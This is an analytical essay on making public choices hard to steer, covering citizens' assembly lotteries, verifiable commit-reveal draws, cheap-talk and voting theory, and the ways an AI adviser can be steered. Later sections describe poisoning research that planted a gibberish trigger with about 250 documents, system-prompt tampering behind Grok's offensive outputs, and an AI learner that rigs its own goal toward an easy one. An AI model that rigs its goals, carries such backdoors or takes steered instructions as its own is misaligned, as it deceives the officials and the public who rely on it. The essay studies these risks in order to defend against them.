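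Quotas give volunteers a reason to lie. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy. The organisers reserve two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change, because they make up 20% of the population. But only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats and has a chance of about 8%. If she says she is less concerned, she competes with four others for two seats and has a 40% chance, and nobody can check her answer. No algorithm can remove this incentive entirely, because filling the quotas from such a lopsided pool requires unequal chances.

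Older software filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) found in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* that this method gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. In one pool of 1,727 people for 110 places, the average chance was 6.4%, but at least one volunteer's was at most 0.03%. Their algorithm, Leximin, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. It raised the lowest chance in that pool to 2.6%, and it was substantially fairer than the older software in nine of the ten pools they tested.

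Leximin does little to limit the highest chances of selection, which makes it easy to manipulate. If a volunteer claims a rare combination of traits that the software needs to give other people a chance, it may pick her every time. Flanigan, Liang and their co-authors proved that, in the worst case, one liar can raise her chance to 100% however large the pool is. They also tested eight real data sets and found Leximin highly manipulable, even after they enlarged the pools by copying them. Algorithms that penalise high chances became much safer as the pools grew, but in every data set these algorithms gave at least one volunteer no chance.

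Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, tried to control both ends with an algorithm called Goldilocks. It minimises the sum

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance,

which grows if anyone's chance is much too high or much too low. In seven of nine real cases, Goldilocks came within 10% of the best possible figure for both the highest and the lowest chance. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because in four of the nine the quotas forced the software to include somebody with certainty, so every algorithm did equally well on the highest chance. In the hardest case, the highest chance under Goldilocks was 1.38 times the best possible, compared with 3.5 times under Leximin.

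The worst cases in these proofs involve well-informed liars who may work together. Organisers' anecdotes suggest that real liars usually act alone and claim to belong to under-represented groups, especially when the claim is hard to check. Organisers can reduce the temptation to lie by recruiting more volunteers, provided they don't use Leximin, or by dropping a quota for a group if few of its members volunteer.

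Even honest volunteers can't tell what the software did with their answers. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) studies a public version of the draw. The software produces 1,000 panels that meet the quotas, numbered 000 to 999. The organisers publish the list without names, and each volunteer can count the panels she is on. If she is on 80, her chance of being selected is 8%. Lottery machines then draw three digits in public to choose the panel. Organisers in Michigan chose an assembly this way in 2020. In 11 real cases, limiting the draw to a published list left the volunteers' chances almost unchanged.

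A volunteer can work out her own chance by counting panels, but she can't learn from the count why the software put certain people together. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out that many lotteries over panels give every individual the same chance, and that details of the program decide which one the organisers get. A dishonest organiser might use this freedom to seat two allies on the same panels. Their algorithm removes this freedom by giving every valid panel an equal chance. In effect, it draws a panel at random, checks the quotas, and redraws if the panel breaks one. These redraws are harmless because a fixed rule triggers them, and nobody can call for one after seeing a panel they dislike.

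This algorithm worked on 78 of 86 real cases, but it gives volunteers less equal chances than Leximin does and is less suited to a public draw. With 1,000 volunteers, a published list of 10,000 panels could still leave a volunteer's chance of selection off by as much as 2.5 percentage points. Each algorithm favours somewhat different volunteers, so organisers should name theirs before they see who has volunteered. Otherwise they could run several and keep the panel they like best.

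### A draw that the bidders can check

The ministry has no quotas to meet, but the five firms may not trust the ministry or each other. Tukey suggested that two people who distrust each other's coins could both toss, with the result depending on whether the coins match. Even if one brings a two-headed penny, the other's fair coin makes a match exactly 50% likely. He also suggested that several people could each name a number and use the sum to decide where to start reading in a table of random numbers.

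If the firms name their numbers in turn, however, the last one can choose the total. They can avoid this with commitments, which are published fingerprints that fix a number without revealing it. (The same technique can fix a whole file, including an AI model.) The draw then has four steps:

1. The ministry publishes the matching: A is 0, B is 1, C is 2, D is 3 and E is 4.
2. Each firm secretly picks a number from 0 to 4 at random. It writes down the number, its own name and a long string of random characters, runs this text through a public mathematical function called a hash, and publishes the short code that comes out.
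3. Once all five codes are public, the firms reveal their texts. Anyone can run a text through the function again and check that it gives the code the firm published.
4. The ministry adds the five numbers and divides by five. The remainder picks the winner.

Suppose the firms reveal 3, 1, 4, 4 and 2. The total is 14, which leaves a remainder of 4, so firm E wins.

The hash makes it practically impossible to work back from the code to the text, or to find a second text with the same code. The random characters are necessary because there are only five possible numbers, and a rival could otherwise compute the code for each one and see which matched. The name prevents a stranger trick. If the other four firms could copy A's code and later repeat whatever A revealed, the total would be five times A's number. The remainder would then always be 0, and A would win every time. (The firms would have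 to like A a lot, but they might have a deal with it.)

One honest firm is enough to make the draw fair. Suppose A, B, D and E conspire and their numbers add up to 10. Firm C's number is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the total is equally likely to be 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14. Each total leaves a different remainder when divided by 5, so each firm has a one in five chance of winning. The same holds whatever the other four numbers add up to, because the conspirators have to commit before they know C's number. Firm C therefore doesn't have to trust the other firms, as long as it chooses at random and keeps its number secret.

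The public is in a weaker position than firm C. If all five firms belong to a cartel, they can agree on their numbers and choose the winner. The ministry can protect against this by committing to a sixth number of its own. This works unless the ministry is also colluding with them.

### The last firm to reveal

The third step of the draw has a flaw. If firm E waits until the other four have revealed their numbers, it can work out the winner before anyone else. If it has won, it reveals its own number. If it has lost, it says that its computer has crashed and the text is gone, and the ministry has to draw again.

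E wins the first draw with a probability of 20%. In the other 80% of cases it forces a redraw, which it wins 20% of the time. Its total chance is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36,

or 36%, and each of the other firms falls to 16%. If E can get away with two redraws, its chance rises to about 49%. Every number in these draws may be perfectly random. E gains only because it can decide, after learning the result, whether the result counts.

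The ministry could require a deposit that a firm loses if it fails to reveal, but the deposit has to be large. Once E knows it has lost, a redraw gives it a 20% chance of winning the contract. If the contract would bring a profit of €1 million, that chance is worth €200,000.

Excluding a firm that fails to reveal seems simpler, and it works if each firm acts alone, but secret partners can exploit it. If D and E are partners, one of them wins the first draw 40% of the time. When they would both lose, E refuses to reveal and is excluded, which gives D a one-in-four chance in the new draw. Their combined chance is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 55%.

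A better remedy is to make the number recoverable without the firm's help. Each firm can split its secret text among, for example, five trustees, so that any three can reconstruct it together but two can't learn anything. A firm then can't affect the draw by going silent, although three dishonest trustees could work together to read the numbers early.

Instead of the firms' numbers, the ministry can use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that issues a 512-bit number every minute, with a digital signature and a link to earlier numbers that makes the record hard to alter later. The ministry could announce on Monday that it will divide Friday's noon number by five and use the remainder. No firm would have a number to withhold, but everyone would have to trust NIST not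 to choose the number or leak it early.

Another beacon, drand, spreads this trust across a group of organisations, including companies and universities. Each holds a share of a secret key, and the group can produce the next number whenever enough members take part. Each round has only one valid number, whichever members contribute, so a member that sees it is about to lose can't change the number by refusing to contribute, and the others can carry on without it. If enough members conspired, they could work out future numbers early. That would help them if they could still influence the pool or the matching, so the ministry should settle both before it names the round.

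### What to fix in advance

The public has no way to check many official draws. In a comment on Equality by Lot's *Criteria for the acceptability of an allotment procedure*, Conall Boyle recalls being called for jury service in 1994 and asking how the court had chosen him. He learned that a clerk picked names "at random" from random pages of the electoral register. The clerk may have been honest, but this method left no way to prove it.

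The post itself proposes that organisers publish the number of people they will select, the pool, the matching and the random procedure, and only then run the draw, once and in public. It would allow small differences between people's chances, of less than 1%. For the ministry, a complete announcement would cover these points:

- **Pool:** the names of the five firms, and the reason for excluding any other bidder.
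- **Weights:** one chance for each firm, after a check that no owner controls two of them.
- **Matching:** the number that stands for each firm.
- **Random source:** the beacon and the exact round, which must still be in the future, and the arithmetic that turns its number into a winner.
- **Redraws:** none, except that if the beacon publishes nothing in that round, the ministry uses the next number it does publish.

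## When an unsteerable choice beats an informed one

A ministry that follows all of these rules still has only a one-in-five chance of picking the best firm. An adviser would usually do better, provided nobody had captured it. A small model can show roughly how likely capture has to be before the ministry should prefer a lottery. The model's numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how often real advisers are captured.

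### A threshold for capture

Suppose the ministry has narrowed the choice to two firms, one of which is better. Honest advice identifies the better firm with probability p, and captured advice identifies it with probability r. The adviser is captured with probability c. The ministry can't tell whether this has happened, and follows the advice either way. The advice is then right with probability

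(1 − c)p + cr = p − c(p − r).

A coin is right half the time, so it does better than the adviser when

c > (p − 1/2) / (p − r).

If p is 0.8 and r is 0.2, the threshold is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If p drops to 0.55 and r stays the same, the threshold is 0.05/0.35, or about 14%.

In both examples, captured advice is worse than chance. If r is 1/2 or more, the threshold is at least 100%, so the coin never beats the adviser on accuracy alone. r can easily be that high. Suppose firm A has bought the adviser, which now always recommends A. If A is the better firm for half of the ministry's contracts, the captured advice is right half the time, the same as the coin.

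r falls below 1/2 only if the steering favours worse options more often than better ones. It often will, because a firm with the best bid has little reason to pay for a recommendation it would get anyway. If firms pay only when honest advice would go against them, captured advice is the reverse of honest advice, and r equals 1 − p. The threshold is then 50% whatever the value of p.

The 14% figure therefore also assumes that whoever steers the advice knows more than the adviser. Without that knowledge, the most they could do is reverse the advice, and reversing advice that is right 55% of the time makes it right 45% of the time, not 20%. A firm might know that its best engineers have just resigned, and bribe someone for that reason. So the coin is much better in near-ties when the bids look alike but the bidders know more than the adviser. If the two firms are equally good, neither the coin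 nor capture reduces accuracy.

### What accuracy leaves out

Although Firm A's bought adviser is as accurate as the coin, few people would think the two equally good. Over 20 contracts, A wins all 20 with the bought adviser and about 10 with the coin. The coin has less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving A all 20. A firm that wins every time may drive its rivals out of business, and it has more money to spend on steering the next decision.

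Firms also waste money trying to gain influence. Suppose a contract would bring a profit of €1 million, and a firm can raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points by spending €60,000 on lobbyists. The extra chance is worth €100,000, so firm A pays. Firm B then does the same, and the odds return to where they started after the two firms have spent €120,000.

People have no reason to pay to lobby a random draw, but they will pay to enter one. In the late 1980s the US Federal Communications Commission held lotteries for mobile telephone licences. Speculators, including dentists and accountants, acquired more than 320,000 tickets, according to New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* (2007). Many formed partnerships that entered the lotteries for hundreds of licences. The ministry's checks on price, solvency and competence would keep most speculators like these out of its own draw.

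Losers may also accept a draw more readily than an AI adviser's recommendation. If a firm can verify the draw, it knows that it lost by chance and that nobody judged it inferior. To accept a loss based on the adviser's recommendation, it has to trust people it can't observe. This advantage of a draw is probably largest when the bids are close, since a firm with a clearly better bid has good reason to resent losing at random.

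The ministry can include these considerations in the model by deciding how much accuracy it would give up for them. Suppose it would give up ten percentage points. The coin is then the better choice when the advice is right less than 60% of the time, and the capture threshold in the first example falls from 50% to 33%. The coin can now be the better choice even if captured advice is no worse than chance. With p at 0.8 and r at 0.5, this happens when the probability of capture exceeds 67%.

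### Capture at scale

So far the probability of capture has been treated as fixed, but it depends on whether people think an adviser is worth capturing. Suppose steering one decision is worth €20,000 to a group of firms, and capturing an adviser, whether an official or an AI system, costs €400,000. The firms break even if the adviser handles 20 cases. An official who handles 10 cases isn't worth capturing, because steering all her decisions would be worth at most €200,000 to them, but steering an AI adviser that handles 1,000 cases could be worth €20 million.

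If 100 officials handled the same 1,000 cases, capturing all the officials would cost €40 million, twice what the firms could gain. Capturing a shared AI adviser would have to cost at least 50 times as much as capturing one official before the firms lost interest. It might cost that much if many people at the supplier had to cooperate and keep quiet, but it could cost less than capturing one official if a single person can change the system's instructions.

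The calculation assumes that one group has a stake in every case. A single bidder that competes for 15 of the 1,000 contracts could gain only €300,000, so it wouldn't pay to take control of the adviser. But an employee of the supplier could take control once and sell recommendations to many bidders.

The captor doesn't have to steer every case. Suppose only 40 of the 1,000 contracts are large enough to be worth €20,000 each, and the firms steer 30 of these. They gain €600,000, which covers the cost of capture. If p is 0.8 and r is 0.2, the adviser's accuracy over all 1,000 cases falls from 80% to 78.2%, which the ministry might never notice. On the 40 large contracts, it falls to 35%. A coin would be better than the adviser for the large contracts, though the ministry would be foolish to use one for everything.

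Dividing the work among officials has a drawback too, because some are easier to bribe than others. If five of the 100 would steer a case for €10,000, any bidder assigned one of them would pay. Those five handle only 50 cases, though, whereas a captured AI adviser puts all 1,000 at risk.

### Advice from an interested party

The ministry could sometimes beat the coin by doing the opposite of what the adviser recommends, but only until the captor expected it. If p is 0.8, r is 0.2 and the probability of capture is 60%, the advice is right only 44% of the time, so doing the opposite would be right 56% of the time. Once the captor expected this, it would have the adviser recommend the firm it wanted to lose.

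Economists study this kind of second-guessing in models of "cheap talk", which is advice that costs nothing to give and that the listener can't verify. The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An expert knows some number, and a decision-maker who doesn't know it has to act on the expert's advice. The expert would like the decision to be somewhat higher than the decision-maker would, and both of them know this. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing strategy, the expert reveals only which of a few ranges the number lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.)

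Wolitzky (2024) teaches a simple version of the model in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, and we can apply it to the ministry. Suppose the right budget for a maintenance contract is equally likely to be any amount from zero to €1 million. An engineer from the trade association knows the right amount. The ministry wants to budget exactly that amount, and the engineer wants it to budget €100,000 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one it wants.

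If the ministry believed whatever figure the engineer gave, she would add €100,000. If it learned to subtract €100,000, she would add €200,000, and so on. She can credibly communicate only whether the cost is below or above €300,000. The ministry then budgets the middle of the range she reports, which is €150,000 or €650,000. If she knew that the cost was exactly €300,000, she would want a budget of €400,000, which is €250,000 away from both, so she would have no reason to prefer either message. If the cost is lower than €300,000, she prefers to say "low", and if it is higher, she prefers to say "high".

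This advice is crude but useful. The ministry's typical error (the root mean square) falls from about €289,000 with no advice to about €176,000. It would fall further, to €100,000, if the ministry always paid the figure the engineer wanted. But the ministry can't credibly promise this, because after hearing the figure it would want to subtract the excess. If the engineer wanted €250,000 extra instead of €100,000, the ministry would learn nothing from her.

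Suppose the ministry asks an AI adviser that always adds €100,000 to the right figure, and nobody can change this. The ministry can subtract €100,000 and get the right figure. The engineer has the same bias, but she adapts to whatever correction the ministry makes. So an adviser with a known, fixed bias can be more useful than a steerable one with a smaller bias.

When there are only two options, an interested adviser may be useless. Wolitzky points out that if the adviser always wants the same option, his advice conveys no information in any equilibrium. Firm C's consultant will recommend firm C whatever he knows, so the ministry should ignore him. He does little harm, because everyone knows who pays him. Sobel and Crawford's result doesn't cover an adviser that someone may have secretly altered, because the decision-maker in their model knows what the expert wants. Secrecy makes capture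 dangerous in the threshold model, where the ministry follows captured advice because it can't tell it from honest advice.

Randomness can help an adviser with a stake in the decision to communicate. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, found that if a small proportion of messages are replaced at random, both sides can be better off. They trace the idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations, so if none arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or never set off. Myerson showed that this uncertainty can make communication possible when a reliable messenger would not. The result depends on both sides choosing suitable strategies and on neither being able to control the noise. It does not justify welcoming random errors in an AI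 adviser.

### Voting schemes that nobody can game

The ministry could also ask five evaluators to rank the five firms, giving four points for first place, three for second and so on down to zero. Suppose three evaluators put firm B first and A second, and a fourth puts A first and B second. B has 15 points and A has 13. The last evaluator prefers A and thinks B is second best. If she ranks them that way, B wins 18 to 17, but if she keeps A first and puts B last, A wins 17 to 15.

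The ministry could remove her incentive to lie by drawing one of the five ballots at random and choosing the firm ranked first on it. If her ballot is drawn, she does best by having put her real favourite first, and otherwise her ballot has no effect. But with this method, A would have a 40% chance of being chosen even though three of the five evaluators prefer B. The ministry could instead draw two firms at random and choose the one that most ballots rank higher, but it may draw the two worst firms.

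In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1977) considers every scheme that turns voters' rankings into a probability for each option. He calls a scheme strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting her ranking. He proves that every strategy-proof scheme is a random mixture of schemes that each either give only one voter any influence or let only two options win. If there are at least three options and the scheme must never choose an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative, the only schemes left are random ballots, in which voters may have unequal chances of being drawn. Gibbard regarded all strategy-proof schemes as "grossly defective" ways to make community decisions.

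He had considered the more attractive idea of selecting the best options by voting and using chance only to break ties, but the theorem rules this out. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, similarly concluded that any scheme that uses only a little chance and respects unanimous preferences is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship. So drawing lots between tied bids under the procurement rules stops anyone from steering the tie-break, but it doesn't remove an evaluator's incentive to misreport her scores beforehand.

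Gibbard's theorem covers only voters who misreport their own preferences. If a bidder bribes one of five evaluators to put A first, a random ballot is as likely to pick her ballot as any other, so the bribed ballot has only a one-in-five chance of deciding the result. The same limit would apply if the ministry followed one of five AI advisers from different suppliers at random, but not if all five were built on the same model and someone could steer that model. A plain draw among the firms is also strategy-proof, because it ignores the ballots.

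### Secret incentives for inspectors

Chance can also protect an informed judgement without replacing it. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) study an inspector who can see whether someone has broken the law and can take a bribe to hide the evidence. Their model applies to settings such as environmental inspections and tax collection.

Suppose a tax evader gains €50,000 and faces a penalty of €100,000 if the inspector reports him. The tax office discovers half of all false reports, and an inspector caught filing one loses her bonus. If every inspector has a bonus of €100,000, hiding the evidence costs an inspector €50,000 on average. The evader would have to pay her at least that much, so he would gain nothing by cheating.

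The tax office can get the same result with an average bonus of €50,000, half as much. It gives the €100,000 bonus to a random half of the inspectors, gives the others nothing, and keeps the assignments secret from taxpayers. If the evader offers €50,000, any inspector might accept, but the bribe uses up the evader's gain. If he offers a small bribe, half of the inspectors will refuse it, so he faces a 50% chance of a €100,000 penalty, which also cancels his gain. Under Ortner and Chassang's formula, the best possible spread of bonuses lowers the average to about €31,000.

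In New York, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors couldn't tell which inspectors were hard to corrupt, so offering a small bribe was risky.

Secret bonuses don't always help. Inspectors may already differ in how reluctant they are to take bribes, and taxpayers may not know how reluctant each one is. Ortner and Chassang show that for some patterns of reluctance, varying the bonuses makes bribery easier, because the inspectors who lose a bonus become much easier to bribe while those who gain one become only slightly harder. The scheme also requires that inspectors can't prove to a taxpayer what their bonus is, and that the tax office sticks to its plan rather than saving money by paying no bonuses. Inspectors may find random pay unfair, so Ortner and Chassang suggest varying how closely the office checks their work instead.

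The threat of a lost bonus can't deter an AI adviser, but the contractor who runs it could lose his business. If the ministry rechecked some recommendations in detail and the contractor couldn't predict which, a bidder would find it harder to agree on a bribe with him. The recommendations would still use all the information the adviser had about the bids.

Randomness can also protect informants. In *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel consider an offender who can threaten to retaliate against anyone who reports him. If the authorities act on every report and on nothing else, he knows when they arrive that somebody has reported him. The authorities therefore have to respond less predictably, so that an inspection doesn't expose the informant.

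### Fixed odds are not enough

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define resistance to steering mathematically for AI systems that learn their goal while already acting on it. They worry that such a system will push the learning towards a goal that is easy to achieve. They call a learning process unriggable if nothing the system does can change which goal it will learn on average, and uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the system can't change.

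Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. Banking pays better. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. Suppose instead that each parent's answer is an independent coin flip. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent she asks, so the process is unriggable. But the parents may disagree, and then the result depends on which one she asks.

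A process of this last kind can be exploited. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides both which side a program plays at chess and which side it should want to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals assigned to heads and tails, but not the sides. Each goal still has a 50% chance, but the program now always has the goal of losing, which is much easier than winning.

A public draw can have the same flaw. Suppose one coin toss decides both which firm gets a contract and which inspector supervises the work. Heads means firm A and inspector X, and tails means firm B and inspector Y. If Y is a friend of firm A and X is a friend of firm B, an official can swap the inspectors before the toss so that the winner always gets its friend. Each firm and each inspector still has a 50% chance of being chosen, so anyone who checked only how often each was chosen would find nothing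 wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple programs on a version of the parents example. In one experiment both parents would have said "doctor", and the program learned to ask neither and go straight for the banker's money. (Officials who avoid commissioning a study because they can guess what it will find are doing much the same.)

The remedy is to make the goal depend on something the system can't influence. If a system is told to follow the instructions that will be in an envelope an hour from now, it can write them itself. It can't do that if it has to follow the instructions that someone put there an hour ago. By the same reasoning, a ministry should settle its criteria before it knows who is bidding.

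These definitions concern steering by the system itself, so they apply to bidders and suppliers only by analogy. A language model with fixed weights also doesn't learn a new goal from each tender. But Armstrong and colleagues end by warning that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, and that applies quite well here. If the ministry can correct its adviser's mistakes during a tender, somebody at the ministry can also steer it. A ministry that gives up this power has to get more things right in advance.

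### When being unsteerable matters

The model and the formal results suggest five conditions under which it is worth giving up information for an aid that nobody can steer:

- Somebody would gain more from steering the aid than it would cost, counting all the cases that depend on it.
- Steered advice would be worse than chance, or would keep favouring the same people.
- Honest advice is only slightly better than chance, or mistakes are cheap.
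- The people who use the advice can't recognise steering and allow for it, or reverse a bad decision later.
- The pool and the data are secure, since otherwise people will steer those instead.

Protection against steering is useful only if someone has both the motive and the means to steer, and it works only if the pool and the data are safe from tampering. The other conditions are matters of degree, so a strong case on one can make up for a weak case on another.

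**The five bidders.** A large contract gives bidders a motive to steer the choice, and the ministry's checks on the firms partly protect the pool. But a draw among five firms picks the best only 20% of the time, so the threshold becomes (p − 1/5) / (p − r). Suppose honest advice finds the best firm 60% of the time (p = 0.6) and captured advice never does (r = 0). The draw then does better only if the probability of capture exceeds 67%. If the checks have already used most of the useful information, and honest advice is right only 30% of the time, the threshold falls to 33%. These figures count every firm except the best as a failure, which understates the draw's value if the second-best firm is nearly as good.

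International evidence suggests that the value of discretion depends on who exercises it. *Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (Bosio, Djankov and colleagues, 2022) compares 187 countries and finds that stricter procurement laws went with better outcomes only where the public sector had low capacity. It suggests that strict rules don't help in high-capacity countries because they prevent officials from excluding poor bidders. The finding is a correlation, and capacity is not the same as honesty, but it fits the model, in which giving up good judgement is a bigger loss than giving up bad judgement.

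Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients. The bed would raise the first patient's chance of survival from 30% to 80%, and the second's from 70% to 80%. Giving it to the first patient would save 0.5 lives on average, compared with 0.1 for the second. Flipping a coin would save 0.3 on average, 0.2 fewer than always choosing the first patient. The coin would do better only if someone steered the bed to the second patient in more than half of such cases.

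A lottery is therefore a poor choice here unless the patients' prospects are very similar. It still matters that nobody can steer the rule, because a mistake can't be reversed. The hospital can get much of that protection by publishing a scoring formula in advance and not letting anyone change it for a particular patient. The remaining weakness is the data, since a doctor who wants the bed for her own patient can raise his score by describing his breathing as worse than it is.

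Firms have a strong motive to steer the selection of tax audits, and a risk score that covers every firm in the country is a tempting target. A firm that gets itself taken off the audit list leaves almost no trace, because the score remains just as accurate for every other firm.

But a draw alone may be too weak to deter evasion. Take the evader who gains €50,000 and faces a €100,000 penalty, and suppose an audit would always catch him. If the tax office audits 1% of firms at random, his expected penalty is only €1,000. If a risk score that nobody has tampered with gives him a 60% chance of an audit, his expected penalty is €60,000, and cheating no longer pays. If he can get himself removed from the audit list for less than €50,000, cheating pays again. The office would do better to keep the score and make it hard to tamper with. Adding some random audits would mean that no firm could buy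 complete safety, though a 1% chance of an audit would do little to deter this evader.

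## Who can steer an AI adviser, and how

An AI adviser has more weak points than the ministry's draw, which few people could tamper with. The developer can steer the adviser, and so can the people whose writing it learns from or looks up, the official who asks for advice, and the bidders. Training can also make a model tend to agree with its user or pursue a goal nobody asked for.

### The developer

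A developer can steer a model through the text it selects for training and the answers it rewards. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) points out that people make countless such decisions, and that each can introduce bias. Retraining is slow and expensive, and an outsider can't detect the steering by inspecting the model's billions of weights.

The system prompt is much easier to change, because it is ordinary text and a new line takes effect as soon as someone saves it. A company that runs its own chatbot writes the prompt itself. In the ministry's case the contractor writes it, so the ministry has to trust two companies.

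The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had altered the prompt on 14 May to make Grok give "a specific response on a political topic", according to IT-Online. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. According to The Star (2025), an employee was responsible, and xAI had also blamed its staff in February, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. xAI promised to publish its prompts so that the public could review every change.

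The July episode began with a change that xAI did publish. Over the 4 July weekend, it told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Late on 7 July, a software update also brought back some instructions xAI had retired. The update was live for 16 hours, according to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. During that time, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread online hate, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025).

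xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which lines had caused this. Its statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, blames three. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of them mentions Hitler or Jews, so somebody who read them beforehand would probably not have predicted the result. According to xAI, they also made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread. The developer had, in effect, made the system easier for its users to steer.

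Publishing prompts helps only if the published text is the text in use. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the "tell it like it is" line did not appear in any prompt xAI had published. xAI still disclosed more than some of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits it with regular releases and finds no transparency about the prompts for Google's and Meta's most advanced systems. But in September 2026 the code-sharing page of SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, showed no update to the Grok prompts since 18 November 2025, so the public version was out of date unless the company had left its prompts unchanged for ten months.

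The *New York Times* used the old prompts to measure how a few lines of text change Grok's answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from an opinion survey, using the system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes one of the questions, which asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say. With a July prompt that asked for politically incorrect answers, it named the left. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to a passage of the *Times* article that FlowingData (2025) quotes. The prompt's author presumably did not want that leftward shift. A version for businesses without the editorial instructions gave more neutral answers.

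In November 2025 Grok began to praise Elon Musk extravagantly, ranking him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Musk said users had manipulated the chatbot. Someone who saw only the posts could not tell whether users or the company that runs Grok had caused them.

Whoever builds and loads the drawing machine in a lottery has a role like that of an AI adviser's developer. If the bidders supply the random numbers themselves, one honest bidder is enough to make the draw fair. Nobody knows how to train a language model with the same guarantee, since an honest contributor to the training doesn't cancel the bias that a dishonest one has introduced.

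### People who supply data and web pages

People can influence a model without access to the developer's computers. In data poisoning, they place documents where the developer is likely to collect them for training, hoping the model will learn a particular behaviour.

A bidder may be able to supply enough training text to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported doing so with about 250 documents. This number worked for models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The behaviour was crude, since the models produced gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. A lasting preference for one contractor would be harder to plant, and the experiment doesn't show that it would survive the developer's later training.

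Planting web pages for a model to find in a search is easier, but researchers disagree about how much it matters. The dispute concerns Pravda, a network of pro-Russian sites that publishes enormous numbers of articles few people read. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A few months later, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and their colleagues tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to the network in 8%. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly when better sources have little on the subject. NewsGuard's test included leading questions and requests from people posing as propagandists, which probably explains part of the difference.

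Even if Alyukov and his colleagues are right, a procurement ministry shouldn't feel very safe. Newspapers cover the war in Ukraine every day, but hardly anyone writes about a medium-sized firm that maintains computer systems. A search for Firm C may turn up mostly its own site and a few articles it has paid for.

The name on a page can influence an AI adviser, as can the content. In one of its small tests, AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The model gave it 0.78 when it was attributed to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the same words were attributed to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. The model treated the foundation as an implausible source, though many people would find the argument more convincing from a former opponent. Someone planting a claim would therefore want it on a respectable site that might be expected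 to make it.

False information about the bids can't affect a draw. The nearest equivalent is tampering with the list of entries. The ministry can check a list of five firms in a minute, but it can't check all the text a model has processed.

### The official who asks

An official can steer an AI adviser without any technical skill, because she writes the question. Guidance for civil servants often encourages them to add context, such as which minister a briefing is for. The two e-mails about AI regulation, which produced opposite verdicts on the same evidence, suggest that such context can reverse the adviser's verdict. An official can look for context that produces the verdict she wants, but she may also supply it by accident when she wants an honest answer.

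An official may also be able to choose the model, as staff at the US Office of Personnel Management can. In October 2026 the research group Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 American election races, three times per race, and insisted on one name. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate (97.4%), while Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (91.7%). An official who knew this could pick the model likely to give the answer she wanted.

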